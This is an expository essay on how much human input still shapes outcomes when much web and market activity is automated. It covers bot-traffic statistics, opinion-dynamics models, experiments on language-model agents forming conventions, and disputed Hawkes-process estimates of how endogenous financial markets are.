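# What happens to human signals when most interactions in a system are between AI agents

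## Human signals and the share of activity that is automated

A human signal is information about what people know, want or believe that enters a system through their actions. A customer sends one by leaving a one-star review for a leaking kettle, as does a voter by casting a ballot or an investor by selling shares after reading a company's accounts. Markets, polls, forums and review sites exist partly to collect such signals and turn them into something other people can use, such as a price or a ranking. Software now produces much of the activity in many of these places, and some of that software responds to other software. Under these conditions, the information people put in might still affect the outcome, fade quickly, or remain in the system in a form from which nobody can extract it.

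Some of this software consists of AI agents, which use a learned model to choose and take actions on someone's behalf. For example, a traveller who has missed a flight can ask an agent to book another, and the agent searches the airlines' sites, picks a seat and pays. A script that emails a newsletter every Monday is also automated, but it makes no choices. Most published statistics on automation count agents and simple scripts together, so they don't show how much activity comes from agents alone.

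Price discovery is the process by which scattered information about an asset's value gets into its price. Suppose one bidder at a used-car auction has noticed a rattle in the gearbox and another knows that the model lasts for decades. Neither tells the other, but both bid accordingly, so the final price partly reflects what each knows. The bidders are trying to estimate the car's fundamental value, which is the economists' term for what an asset is worth given the facts about it, as opposed to its current price.

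Opinion discovery is the equivalent of price discovery for views, the way a society or institution finds out what people think. A town council does this on a small scale when it surveys residents about moving a bus stop. There are decades of records on how automated participants affect price discovery in markets and far fewer on how they affect opinion discovery, so it helps to know how a market works before asking what also applies to opinion discovery.

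### How an electronic market works

A modern stock exchange is essentially a computer that keeps a list of offers called the order book. The book holds orders to buy at a stated price or lower and orders to sell at a stated price or higher. Each order stays in the book until someone trades with it or its owner cancels it. A trade happens when someone submits an order to accept a price already in the book.

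Suppose the lowest-priced sell orders for a share are 200 shares at $10.01, 300 at $10.02 and 500 at $10.05. Someone sends an order to buy 400 at the best prices available. It takes all 200 at $10.01 and another 200 at $10.02, which raises the lowest price on offer by a cent, to $10.02. An order for 600 would have raised it to $10.05. If 5,000 shares had been on offer at $10.01, neither order would have moved the price. The market would then have had more liquidity, which is how much people can buy or sell without moving the price much.

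Much of the liquidity comes from market makers, traders who continually offer both to buy and to sell. A market maker might bid $10.00 and offer at $10.01, earning a cent per share when it buys from one trader and sells to another. But if people who have heard bad news keep selling to it at $10.00, it ends up with shares worth less than it paid. Market makers therefore watch the incoming orders and lower both of their prices after a run of selling, because the selling is evidence of bad news. This is one of the main ways private knowledge reaches a price without anyone announcing it.

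Programs now do much of this work. In algorithmic trading, a program decides the timing, price or size of orders. The program need not involve AI and may follow a very simple rule. A pension fund that wants to sell a million shares will often use a program that splits the sale into small orders and submits them over the day, so that no single order uses up all the buy orders in the book. Here the program chooses how to carry out a sale that a person decided on. The term "high-frequency trader" is narrower and means a firm or account that trades automatically at very high speed and holds positions only briefly. Many market makers are high-frequency traders.

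### How much web traffic is automated

The best-known recent figure comes from Cloudflare, a company that delivers web pages for other sites and filters out attacks. On June 3, 2026, its chief executive, Matthew Prince, announced that bot traffic had overtaken human traffic. *‘Bots have now passed human traffic online,’ Cloudflare boss laments* (Tyson, 2026) gave the split as 57.5% automated requests and 42.5% human. Cloudflare's own reports are less exact. *Content Independence Day, one year on* (Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear) put the non-human share at more than 50%, based on a network that carries over 20% of the web. *The Internet has a second audience* (Cloudflare, 2026), published on September 30, gave the same figure for traffic to the company's sites and described AI agents as the fastest-growing part.

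A second Cloudflare figure is much lower. TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026) uses the company's public data for all web requests and puts the automated share at 35.2% in June 2026 and 35.49% for July to September, up from 30.13% a year earlier. The two June figures, 57.5% and 35.2%, almost certainly differ because they have different denominators. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right*, describes the 57.5% as a share of *webpage* requests, meaning requests for the page itself. When a person opens a page, the browser also requests every image, font and script on it. A crawler, a program that goes from page to page collecting their contents, often requests only the text. Counting all requests therefore inflates the human share, and counting only page requests removes most of that effect.

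The June 2026 crossover may not have been the first time bots made more page requests than people. *The 2025 Cloudflare Radar Year in Review* (Belson) reports that non-AI bots made half of all page requests at the start of 2025, seven percentage points more than people did. That puts the human share at about 43%, close to its level in June 2026. In between, it had recovered to 47% by December 2, 2025. If the two series are comparable (the classification may have changed), the June crossover was partly a return to an earlier level.

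Estimates differ between firms. Thales, a French technology group that sells protection against bots, puts them at 53% of traffic and dates the crossover to 2023, as Osmonbekov reports. No company sees the whole web, and TechnologyChecker points out that security vendors mostly see the login pages, checkouts and data interfaces they defend, where automated abuse is concentrated. Agents that drive an ordinary browser can also pass for people, while filters sometimes flag real visitors as bots. On September 24, 2026, the automated share of all requests jumped by about two points in the United States, Germany and Singapore, which TechnologyChecker reads as a probable change in what Cloudflare classifies as a bot. National figures can mislead too. More than 90% of requests from Gibraltar looked automated in June, which TechSpot's *Bots have officially overtaken humans on the internet* (2026)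 attributes to factors such as hosting and routing rather than to a large number of bot operators there.

Most of this bot activity is copying. Cloudflare's tracker, *Bot Traffic Worldwide*, defines bot traffic as any non-human traffic, so it counts search-engine indexers and price scrapers as well as AI agents. Belson found that AI bots made only 4.2% of page requests on average in 2025, and that Google's crawler, which serves both search and AI training, made another 4.5%. Weiss and colleagues found that, among requests from crawlers whose purpose Cloudflare could identify, 52% were made to gather material for training AI models in June 2026, up from 22% in spring 2025.

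Cloudflare's "user action" category, in which software visits a page because somebody has just asked a chatbot a question, is the closest to an agent at work. It made up 3.66% of AI crawling in the third quarter of 2026, by TechnologyChecker's reading of the data. Belson measured a more than 21-fold rise in this category between January and early December 2025. The security firm HUMAN Security, which Osmonbekov cites, reported growth of 7,851% in a year, or roughly an 80-fold increase, for agents that click links and fill in forms. The research firm PitchBook estimates that agents so far do about 1% of the roughly $20 trillion of work that people could plausibly hand to them.

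### How much trading is automated

Exchanges know exactly who sends them orders, so one might expect cleaner numbers here. They are cleaner, but the answer still depends heavily on what one counts. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the European Union's markets regulator, showed this in its first study of high-frequency trading, which covered 100 stocks from nine countries in May 2013, as the law firm CMS notes in *ESMA* (2014). The regulator identified high-frequency trading in two ways. One method counted only firms that specialise in it. The other looked at behaviour stock by stock, and so also caught investment banks that trade at high frequency in some shares and not in others. WatersTechnology's *HFT May Account for Three Quarters of European Equity Orders* gives the results:

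| High-frequency share of | Specialist firms only | Any firm behaving that way |
|---|---|---|
| Value traded | 24% | 43% |
| Number of trades | 30% | 49% |
| Number of orders | 58% | 76% |

So the same market in the same month was 24% or 76% high-frequency. The gap between orders and value has a simple cause. High-frequency traders post and cancel orders constantly as conditions change, most of those orders never lead to a trade, and the trades that do result tend to be small. For the United States, WatersTechnology's *Four years of academic study on HFT yields complicated results* put high-frequency trading at just over half of share volume, in an article that quotes the European range from 2013 and so describes the past decade more than the present. (US data from around the crash of May 2010, which a later section covers, split the traders up more finely.)

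Algorithmic trading includes high-frequency trading but also slower activity, such as the pension fund's gradual selling program. The most useful recent figure for the whole category comes from India's National Stock Exchange, which found that algorithms accounted for roughly 54% of the value of share trades by the end of February 2025, according to Business Standard. Algorithms came to dominate share trading there last, because most of the people trading shares are individuals. They had already dominated trading in futures and other derivatives, including those on currencies and interest rates, for most of a decade.

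Newer Indian data point the same way but don't replace that number. Servers that trading firms place next to the exchange's own, to save fractions of a second, accounted for a record 43.4% of share turnover in the financial year that began in April 2026, according to TradingQnA's *NSE Market Pulse June 2026* (2026), a forum summary of the exchange's monthly report. This figure is better read as a minimum for automated trading than as an estimate of it, because programs can also trade from further away. Business Standard (2026) found that terminals where a broker's dealer enters the orders fell from over 60% of turnover in the year to March 2015 to about 25% in the year to March 2026. The other 75% is not all algorithmic, because it includes people trading on their phones.

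None of these figures measures the share of trading done by AI agents, because the algorithms they count may be anything from a learned model to a program that places orders on a timer. ESMA referred to the "extended use of artificial intelligence in algorithmic trading" when it briefed national supervisors in February 2026, so more algorithmic trading now appears to involve AI.

### Traffic, interaction and influence

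People who quote these numbers often confuse three quantities: the share of traffic that is automated, the share of interactions in which both sides are machines, and the share of influence that machines have on the outcome. A shopping trip shows how they differ. Someone looking for shoes might visit four or five websites, while a chatbot with the same task may search as many as 5,000, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Suppose a woman asks a chatbot for running shoes, it reads 5,000 pages, and she opens one of them and buys a pair.

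Measured by traffic, this purchase is more than 99.9% automated. If she had browsed the shops herself, buying the same pair of shoes would have been 0% automated. Much of the shift in Cloudflare's numbers could come from people changing how they look things up, without any of them leaving the web. IBM staff made roughly this point in *The web’s top user?*, where one of them, Sandi Besen, noted that a single query to a research agent sets off about 20 searches.

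The share of activity that is automated is different from the share of interactions that are between machines. In an interaction between machines, two programs each choose what to do based on what the other has done. The shoe search contains almost none of these, because a shop's server sends the same page to any crawler that requests it. If the shop replaced the page with a sales agent and the two programs haggled, that would count, as would two agents replying to each other on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

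Trades with a program on both sides are common in markets, but the headline share of algorithmic trading is not enough to work out how common. If programs account for a share *p* of traded value, counting buyers and sellers together, then the share of value with a program on *both* sides is between 2*p* − 1 and *p*. For the Indian figure of 54%, assuming the exchange counts this way, that range is 8% to 54%. If programs and people were matched at random, the share would be *p*², or about 29%. At the low end of the range, a person would be on at least one side of 92% of trading by value, even though algorithms do most of the trading.

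People's influence on a price, ranking or survey result is how much it would have changed if they had known, wanted or believed something different while the software stayed the same. In the shoe search, the woman had a lot of influence, because all 5,000 requests would have gone to other pages if she had asked for winter boots. The chatbot has influence too, since it decides which shoes she sees, but her request still shaped the result of an almost entirely automated process. The pension fund's sale is similar. A program sends every order and another program may well be buying, but the price still falls because some people at the fund decided to sell.

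Human signals can also be lost when people carry out all the activity. Ten committee members might each ask the same chatbot how to vote and then follow its advice. Every vote would come from a person, so a traffic count would show no automation, but the result would reflect almost nothing that the ten members knew.

The rest of the text is about influence, which is the hardest of the three to measure because server logs and exchange records don't contain it. Measuring it requires changing the human input, or finding a case where it changed on its own, and then checking whether the outcome also changed.

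## Why a small human share can still decide the outcome

Suppose other agents write 98% of what each agent reads and people write the remaining 2%. People might still have all the influence, because the agents may only be passing around what people told them a few steps earlier. Sociologists, economists and physicists have studied when this happens, mostly with simple mathematical models of how opinions spread through a group.

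### Averaging, stubbornness and zealots

The statistician Morris DeGroot introduced the best-known of these models in 1974. Each person in a group holds an opinion, written as a number, and in each round moves to a weighted average of their own opinion and their neighbours' opinions, with fixed weights. *The DeGroot Learning Model* (Wolitzky, 2022) gives an example with three people. The first gives all three opinions equal weight. The second splits her weight evenly between herself and the first. The third gives a quarter of her weight to the second and keeps the rest for herself. If the first person starts at 1 and the other two start at 0, all three eventually agree on 3/11. So the first person has 3/11 of the long-run influence and the others have 4/11 each, even though only the first listens to the third. Influence here depends on who listens to whom and on how readily each person changes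 her mind.

In DeGroot's model, people start with an opinion and receive no new outside information. Friedkin and Johnsen (1990), in *Social influence and opinions*, let the circumstances that formed each person's opinion keep acting on it. In the usual version, a person's new opinion is λ times the weighted average of the group's opinions from the last round, plus (1 − λ) times her own original opinion. The group's opinions usually settle without reaching agreement, because each person's original opinion keeps influencing her current one. DeGroot's model is the limit as λ approaches 1.

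*Opinion fluctuations and disagreement in social networks* (Acemoglu, Como and colleagues, 2010) models the other extreme, in which a few stubborn members, such as a newspaper or a political party, never change their opinions while everyone else averages their own with those of others. In the long run, everyone else's expected opinion is a weighted average of the stubborn members' opinions, whatever opinions they started with. If the stubborn members disagree, the others' opinions keep drifting between theirs.

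Physicists call such people zealots and usually study them in the voter model, where each voter repeatedly copies a randomly chosen neighbour. Mobilia's *Does a single zealot affect an infinite group of voters?* showed that one zealot can eventually win over an infinite population arranged along a line or on a flat grid. In three or more dimensions, the zealot's effect fades with distance. A later paper, *On the Role of Zealotry in the Voter Model* (2007), put equal numbers of zealots on two opposing sides and found that the share of zealots needed to keep either side's lead below a given level shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the number of voters. A population 100 times larger needs only ten times as many zealots.

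A human signal that keeps arriving regardless of what the agents do influences the group like a member who never changes their opinion. Unfortunately, a bias shared by all the agents has the same effect.

### A worked example

The following illustration has both. Its numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

A large population of shopping agents rates the leaking kettle out of 100, and the agents' average rating is *x*. The kettle's owners would give it 40, which is the human signal, *h*. The agents all run on similar models, which have picked up a liking for the brand and would give it 80 if left to themselves. Call this shared bias *m*. In each round, the agents put weight α on the owners' reviews, weight β on the shared bias, and the rest on one another's latest ratings. The average then becomes

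α*h* + β*m* + (1 − α − β)*x*.

The rating comes to rest when a round leaves it unchanged, that is, when *x* = α*h* + β*m* + (1 − α − β)*x*. Moving the last term to the left gives (α + β)*x* = α*h* + β*m*, so the resting point is

*x* = (α*h* + β*m*) / (α + β).

The human weight in this result is α/(α + β). The number of agents and how much they attend to one another both cancel out, so people's influence depends only on their weight relative to that of the shared bias.

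Mutual attention does affect how quickly the agents' rating settles. Each round multiplies the gap between the current rating and its resting point by 1 − α − β. With α = 0.02 and no shared bias, people alone determine the resting point, but the gap takes about 34 rounds to halve. If the resting point is 40 and the agents start at 80, their rating is about 60 after 34 rounds and 50 after 68.

When bias is added with β = 0.02, the human weight is 50% and the rating settles at 60. With β = 0.08, the human weight is 20% and the rating settles at 72, even though the agents give one another only 90% of the total weight, down from 98% without bias. Judging the danger by how much the agents listen to one another would therefore rank these cases in the wrong order.

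Suppose instead that an independent random error with variance σ² hits the average in every round. Part of each error carries over into the next round, so the variance *V* of the rating settles where *V* = (1 − α − β)²*V* + σ². The agents therefore multiply the variance of the errors by 1/(1 − (1 − α − β)²).

| | No bias | Mild bias | Strong bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on owners' reviews (α) | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
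| Weight on shared bias (β) | 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Weight on one another | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Human weight in the result | 100% | 50% | 20% |
| Final rating | 40 | 60 | 72 |
| Rounds for a gap to halve | 34 | 17 | 7 |
| Variance multiplied by | 25 | 13 | 5 |

If a typical shock is 2 points, the unbiased agents' ratings vary by about 10 points either side of the right answer, while the strongly biased agents' ratings stay within about 5 points of the wrong one. Heavy mutual attention slows correction and amplifies noise, and shared bias displaces the human signal. Averaging the ratings over a long period reduces the noise but not the bias. The biased ratings will probably look more trustworthy because they settle quickly and vary less.

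A short test of human influence would barely distinguish these cases. Suppose a bad batch of kettles lowers the owners' verdict by 10 points. In the first round, the agents' rating falls by 0.2 points in every case. After ten rounds, it has fallen by 1.8 points with no bias, 1.7 with mild bias and 1.3 with strong bias. The three falls approach their final values of 10, 5 and 2 points only much later.

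It also matters that people keep contributing. If the owners post their reviews once and then stop, α drops to zero and any shared bias wins in the end, however weak it is. With β = 0.02, half of the owners' original effect is left after 34 rounds and 1% after about 228. (A later section looks at how human influence faded along chains of replies on a real network of agents.)

### Whether language models behave this way

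Language models often behave like averagers. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) compared simulated discussions with both classical models. Agents running on DeepSeek V3 followed DeGroot's rule closely. Mistral Large agents fitted worst and may form opinions in some other way.

There is also evidence of something like *m*. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) covers four models, each of which slightly distorted the opinions it passed on. Llama, for example, shifted all of them downward. In groups that simply averaged opinions, distortions that leaned in one direction built up into a confident but wrong consensus. Groups whose members stayed anchored to their initial opinions, as in Friedkin and Johnsen's model, ended up much closer to the result of undistorted averaging. Such anchoring helps people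 only if the initial opinions came from people, because anchoring an agent to its model's own first guess just gives it a larger β.

### Conventions and committed minorities

A rating can settle anywhere between two views, but many collective choices have no workable compromise, such as whether drivers keep to the left or the right. Researchers study these choices with the naming game, in which randomly paired players each pick a name and score points if the names match.

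In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) ran the game with groups of 24 agents that all used the same language model. Each agent chose from ten letters, gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch, and saw only its last five interactions. The prompt didn't mention a wider population. With three of the four models tested, the whole group still agreed on one letter by about round 15, where a round is as many interactions as there are agents. Populations of 200 agreed about as quickly.

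Some letters won far more often than others, even when individual agents had shown no preference. In one test with the letters Q and M, agents with no history chose each about half the time. But an agent that had played M and then Q, mismatching both times, chose M next in 85% of cases, while an agent that had played Q and then M, also mismatching both times, chose Q in only 45%. Small asymmetries like this tipped whole populations toward M. A shared bias may appear only once agents interact, so questioning one agent alone is an unreliable way to estimate *m*. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) adds that interaction can also override individual agents' preferences, and that the outcome changes with group size.

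Flint Ashery and colleagues then added committed agents, which always played the losing name, to populations that had already agreed. For Llama 3, 2% was enough to overturn the weaker convention, which is a single agent in a population of 48. For Llama 2, overturning the stronger convention took 67%. Llama 3.1 agents abandoned the weaker convention even without committed agents. The tipping point in experiments with people was about 25%, and in theoretical models it falls between 10% and 40%.

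Later studies have mostly widened this range:

- Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested committed shares of 10% to 40% in groups of 24. Of nine models that formed conventions and went through this test, two tipped at 20%, two at 30% and three at 40%. The other two never tipped.
- Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, found that the direction of change can matter more than anything else. In one DeepSeek population, 3% could replace one word with another, but the reverse change took more than 63%. For a different pair of words the figures were 21% and 29%. The tipping share also varied with population size before levelling off in large populations.
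- Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, simulated 1,000 to 100,000 agents, using choice probabilities extracted from four models, and measured tipping in populations of 10,000. On a network with a few very well-connected members, the median tipping share was 3% when the committed agents held the best-connected positions, 16% when they were placed at random and 35% when they held the worst-connected ones.

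This evidence doesn't establish a single tipping share for AI agents in general, and none of these numbers should be carried over to a newer model. I put more weight on the pattern in the network results, which held in every condition Passaro and colleagues tested.

 Where the committed members sit matters as much as how many there are.

The committed members in these experiments were programs, but their partners saw only the names they picked, so persistent people could in principle have the same effect. On that network, about 300 of them in the right positions might switch a population of 10,000 to a different name. Anyone who wants to manipulate the group could use the same method, because no name is more correct than another and a committed minority needs persistence rather than knowledge.

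Critics have objected that language models have read about the naming game and may be reproducing its published results. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), by the original researchers, points to the collective bias, which appeared even among agents with no initial preference. Bin Tareaf's results support a different doubt, because agents running on the same model seemed to agree mainly because they already favoured the same names. When each agent saw the list of names in a different order, seven of eight models still reached agreement every time, but took roughly 1.5 to 2.6 times as long.

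### When the people give way

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, put people and agents together in groups of 24. Members spent 40 rounds describing the same abstract shape to randomly chosen partners. With three agents in the group, agreement was 8% stronger than among people alone, and the agents tended to adapt to the people. With eight agents, agreement fell by 23%. With 18 agents and six people, it recovered, but the group settled on the agents' kind of description. Groups led by people used words such as "rabbit" and "sit", while groups led by agents used "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical".

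Six people out of 24 is 25%, the share that was enough for a committed minority in the human experiments. But these six weren't committed, and they moved toward the agents' way of describing the shape much more than the agents moved toward theirs, even though people in these agent-heavy groups agreed less with the final description. In the kettle example's terms, *h* had drifted toward *m*. A small human share can decide the outcome only if people keep reporting what they themselves think. The evidence comes from one family of models and very few people in the agent-heavy groups, so the exact thresholds may not hold elsewhere.

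### What the averaging model leaves out

The agents in the worked example settle at the same point wherever they start, but groups that follow the majority can have two such resting points. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) describes groups of 20 to 500 language-model agents in which the majority's influence stayed about as strong, or grew, as the group got larger. If that influence is strong enough, an early lead can become hard to reverse, and a small, steady amount of human input may then have no effect until it crosses a tipping point.

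The example also assumes that nobody has a reason to lie, but a kettle manufacturer's agent might report 100 to raise the average. *Opinion Dynamics and Wisdom under Conformity* (Buechel, Hellmann and Klößner, 2014) models a milder form of misreporting, in which people shift their stated opinions toward or away from those of their neighbours. The others then average these stated opinions, which may differ from what people believe.

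The weights α and β can also change. Friedkin and Johnsen allowed for this in 1990, and *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts* (2026) gives evidence that each language-model agent's influence depends on the question. Within the same system, people might therefore have a lot of influence when the question is about kettles and almost none when it is about mortgages.

Finally, agents may ignore views too far from their own. Wolitzky describes a version of the model in which people average only opinions within some distance of theirs, and the group can split into camps that each reach a separate consensus. Suppose the shopping agents start at 80 and disregard any rating more than 30 points away. They then never count the owners' rating of 40, so even with no shared bias, the human weight falls from 100% to zero, although the owners post as many reviews as before.

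## How much of a market's activity is a reaction to itself

A share price can move because a central bank has just cut interest rates, or because a trading program responded to a price change a second earlier. Price changes caused by something outside the market are called exogenous, and those triggered by earlier price changes are called endogenous. Since 2012, physicists and statisticians have tried to measure how much of a market's activity is endogenous. Their estimates for the years since 2007 range from 41% to nearly 100%, though not all are for the same market, and much of the disagreement is about how to measure it.

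### The Hawkes process

Most of these estimates use a model that the statistician Alan Hawkes introduced in the early 1970s and seismologists adopted (Bacry, Mastromatteo and Muzy, 2015, *Hawkes processes in finance*). An earthquake raises the chance of aftershocks, which can have aftershocks of their own. In markets, an event is usually a change in the mid-price, the point halfway between the highest bid and the lowest offer in the order book. The price of the latest trade is less useful because it moves between bid and offer as sellers and buyers take turns, even when neither quote has changed.

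The model starts with a background rate, μ, at which outside events arrive. Each event, whatever its cause, then briefly raises the chance of more. The total rate of events at time *t* is

λ(*t*) = μ + Σ φ(*t* − *t*ᵢ),

where the sum runs over all earlier events, *t*ᵢ is the time of event *i*, and the function φ gives the extra rate that an event still contributes after a certain delay. Often φ fades exponentially. For example, an event might add 0.07 events per second at first, 0.026 after ten seconds and almost nothing after a minute.

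Adding up this extra rate over all delays gives the average number of further events that one event directly triggers. This number is the branching ratio, *n*, and in the example it is 0.7. So an outside event directly triggers 0.7 others on average. Each of those triggers another 0.7, which makes 0.49 in the second generation, 0.343 in the third, and so on. As long as *n* is below 1, the reactions add up to

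*n* + *n*² + *n*³ + … = *n*/(1 − *n*).

With the outside event included, the total is 1 + *n*/(1 − *n*) = 1/(1 − *n*). The reactions divided by the total equal *n*, so the branching ratio is also the share of events that are endogenous. If outside events arrive three times a minute and *n* is 0.7, there are ten events a minute, and seven of them are reactions.

| Branching ratio *n* | Events in all per outside event | Endogenous share |
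|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 30% |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 70% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 90% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 95% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99% |

The same arithmetic applied to the unbiased kettle agents. They put 98% of their weight on one another, so a change in the owners' verdict eventually had 1/(1 − 0.98) = 50 times as much effect as in the first round. Similarly, in a Hawkes process with *n* = 0.9, only a tenth of events come from outside, but every reaction can be traced back to one of them, so all activity would eventually stop if the outside events did.

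At *n* = 1, each event triggers one more on average. Any one chain of reactions eventually dies out, but the average chain length is infinite, and if outside events keep arriving at a steady rate, total activity never settles. Activity grows exponentially while *n* stays above 1. Physicists call *n* = 1 the critical point, by analogy with the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. Just below it, small changes in *n* have large effects. Raising *n* from 0.95 to 0.99 multiplies the activity that follows each outside event by five.

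### Rising endogeneity, or just faster reactions?

Filimonov and Sornette (2012), in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, fitted the model to the E-mini S&P 500, an electronically traded futures contract on the main index of large US companies. They used 24 million mid-price changes from January 1998 to August 2010, in windows of 10 to 30 minutes, short enough to treat the background rate as roughly constant. The branching ratio was about 0.3 until mid-2000, reached 0.6 by late 2002, and stayed between 0.7 and 0.8 from 2007. The exogenous share of price changes therefore fell from about 70% to under 30%.

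Trading volume grew more than a hundredfold over the same period, so they checked whether the rise in *n* merely reflected busier markets. When they kept the number of price changes in each day but randomized their times, *n* did not rise.

Filimonov and Sornette linked the rise to automated trading, but the dates fit poorly. High-frequency trading made up under 10% of US share orders in the early 2000s and, by industry estimates, more than 60% of US trading in 2009. In the study's estimates, *n* doubled between mid-2000 and late 2002, when high-frequency trading was still rare, and then rose only from 0.6 to between 0.7 and 0.8 as high-frequency trading came to make up most of the market. Slower kinds of algorithmic trading or the rallies and panics that followed the dot-com bubble might explain the early rise. The study did not include a less automated market from the same years for comparison.

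*Critical reflexivity in financial markets* (Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud, 2013) studied the same contract and found no rise. It modelled the effect of an event as fading by a power law, which is much slower than exponential fading and allows some reactions to come hours or days later, and it fitted two months of trading at a time. The estimated branching ratio stayed close to 1 from 1998 to 2011, while the shortest reaction time shrank at roughly the rate computers got faster.

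To explain the discrepancy, they simulated markets in which the branching ratio *n* was always 1 and only the reaction time shortened, then analysed them with 30-minute windows and exponential fading, as Filimonov and Sornette had done. The estimated ratio was below 1 and climbed year after year, much like the published one. In 1998, many reactions took longer than half an hour, so the short windows missed them. As trading sped up, the windows captured more of them. On this account, automation made the market's reactions faster without adding to their number. Both sides agree that reactions within half an hour became more common.

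Filimonov and Sornette (2013), in *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model*, replied that ordinary flaws in the data can produce an estimate near 1 whatever the truth. They showed this with artificial data in which they had set *n* themselves:

| Flaw in the data | True *n* | Estimated *n* |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormally long gaps between 1% of events | 0.7 | about 0.98 |
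| Time stamps less exact than they look | 0 | about 0.86 |
| A mix of calm and busy periods | 0 | about 1 |

The long gaps did this only when the model assumed power-law fading. With exponential fading, the estimate stayed near 0.7.

The time-stamp problem arises because exchanges in the early 2000s sent out updates in bundles roughly a second apart. Hardiman and colleagues treated the times as accurate to a millisecond, so price changes spread across a second could look like a tight burst of reactions.

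The mix of calm and busy periods is harder to avoid, because trading on this contract could vary two- to fivefold from day to day within two months. Hardiman and colleagues had corrected for the average pattern of a trading day, but that doesn't help on an unusual day. On September 18, 2007, the US Federal Reserve set its interest rate at 4.75% when investors expected 5%, and trading surged at about 2 p.m. Although the cause came from outside the market, much of the burst would still count as endogenous after the correction.

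Filimonov and Sornette calculated what the power law implies with typical values from the dispute and a shortest reaction time of one second: 5% of direct reactions would take more than 489 trading days, and 1% would take more than 57,000, which is over two centuries. Traders don't react to a one-tick price change after that long, so the slow tail of the curve more likely reflects gradual changes in outside conditions, which the model had no other way to fit.

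Both sets of estimates are therefore suspect, and they probably err in opposite directions. Filimonov and Sornette said in 2012 that their short windows most likely made *n* too low. Long windows that combine calm and busy days make it too high.

### Telling outside bursts from internal ones

The Federal Reserve example shows a general problem. If the background rate in the model can't jump when news arrives, a higher branching ratio, *n*, is the only way to fit the burst of trading that follows. In *Hawkes process model with a time-dependent background rate*, Omi, Hirata and Aihara (2017) let the background rate change quickly. They applied the model to 122 trading sessions of Nikkei 225 mini futures, a contract on Japanese shares, in the first half of 2016. The branching ratio averaged 0.41, compared with 0.81 on the same data with a constant background rate.

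The gap was especially wide on days with big news. On April 28, 2016, the Bank of Japan disappointed investors by leaving its policy unchanged. A background rate that could change direction only every half hour gave *n* = 0.87 for that session, and the more flexible one gave 0.48. Across all the sessions, only the flexible version passed a statistical test of fit to the data. These results can't settle the argument about the S&P contract, because they come from a different market and different years, but they show that the assumption about outside news can by itself roughly halve or double the estimate of *n*.

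Later work on the S&P contract also points away from the critical point. In *The endo–exo problem in high frequency financial price fluctuations and rejecting criticality*, Wheatley, Wehrli and Sornette (2019) argue that trends, shocks and shifts create a false appearance of long memory when modelled badly. In *Scale-, time- and asset-dependence of Hawkes process estimates*, Wehrli, Wheatley and Sornette (2021) found that *n* barely depended on the length of the window for this contract and the euro–dollar exchange rate, whereas earlier reports had *n* approaching 1 as windows got longer. Sornette co-wrote both papers and was a party to the original dispute, so they aren't independent confirmation.

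A flexible background rate carries the opposite risk, because the fit can count a burst that the market generated itself as background activity. Sornette (2026), in *Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes*, simulated short internal bursts with *n* = 1.35. When the background rate could vary as fast as the burst, one common method estimated that rate at six times its true level during the burst and *n* at only 0.90.

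The total number of events per minute can't tell the two explanations apart, since more outside events and stronger reactions can produce exactly the same rise. Only the delays between events can. Outside events arrive regardless of what happened just before, while reactions follow earlier events after a typical delay. Sornette finds that this works under three conditions:

- The burst must contain enough events. If *n* rises only to 1.05, it takes about 2,000 of them to have an even chance of detecting that it went above 1.
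- Outside conditions must change slowly compared with the typical reaction time. Otherwise the delays look the same in both cases.
- The typical reaction time must be known, or the data must be good enough to estimate it. In simulations of a purely outside surge, the method wrongly reported an internal burst 4% of the time with the right reaction time and 34% of the time with one twice as long.

Markets may often fail the second condition. Trading programs react to an interest-rate announcement within a fraction of a second, and they react to one another about as fast.

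The same paper offers another explanation for estimates near 1. Sornette simulated systems in which *n* was 0.65 except during one burst at 1.35. A standard fit, which assumes that *n* is constant, gave a typical estimate of 0.96, although the average over time was 0.79. About 92% of events were reactions, so the rule that *n* equals the endogenous share also fails when *n* varies. A market that seems to stay just below the critical point might be well below it most of the time and occasionally cross it. Nobody has yet shown that this happens in markets. Sornette tested the method on a 2015 outbreak of the disease MERS in South Korea, where hospital and contact-tracing records give a partial check on who infected whom.

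### Price jumps with and without news

A more direct approach is to check whether there was any news. Marcaccioli, Bouchaud and Benzaquen (2021), in *Exogenous and Endogenous Price Jumps Belong to Different Dynamical Classes*, matched minute-by-minute prices for 300 New York stocks from 2015 through 2019 with articles published on Bloomberg. They defined a jump as a price move more than about four times the usual size for that stock and time of day, and grouped jumps that came close together. They counted a group as news-related if it began between one minute before and four minutes after relevant news appeared.

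On average, price swings barely grew before a news jump, but they grew for up to 75 minutes before a jump without news. The market also calmed down faster after news jumps. According to the fitted curves, the extra volatility an hour after a news jump was about 6% of its level after one minute, compared with about 19% for the other jumps. Two hours after a news jump, prices were even calmer than they had been before it, perhaps because the news had resolved some uncertainty.

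Earlier researchers had found similar patterns in YouTube views and Amazon book sales. A sudden peak that fades quickly suggests an outside cause, such as a prominent review, while a gradual build-up with a slow decline suggests that people are telling one another about the video or book.

Shape is much less reliable for classifying a single jump. Marcaccioli and colleagues trained a classifier on the shapes. Given one jump with news and one without, it would pick out the news jump about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of its errors may be due to wrong labels, because the researchers called a jump "endogenous" if they found no matching headline. A rumour, a leak or a large investor's private research could cause a jump without appearing in the news database.

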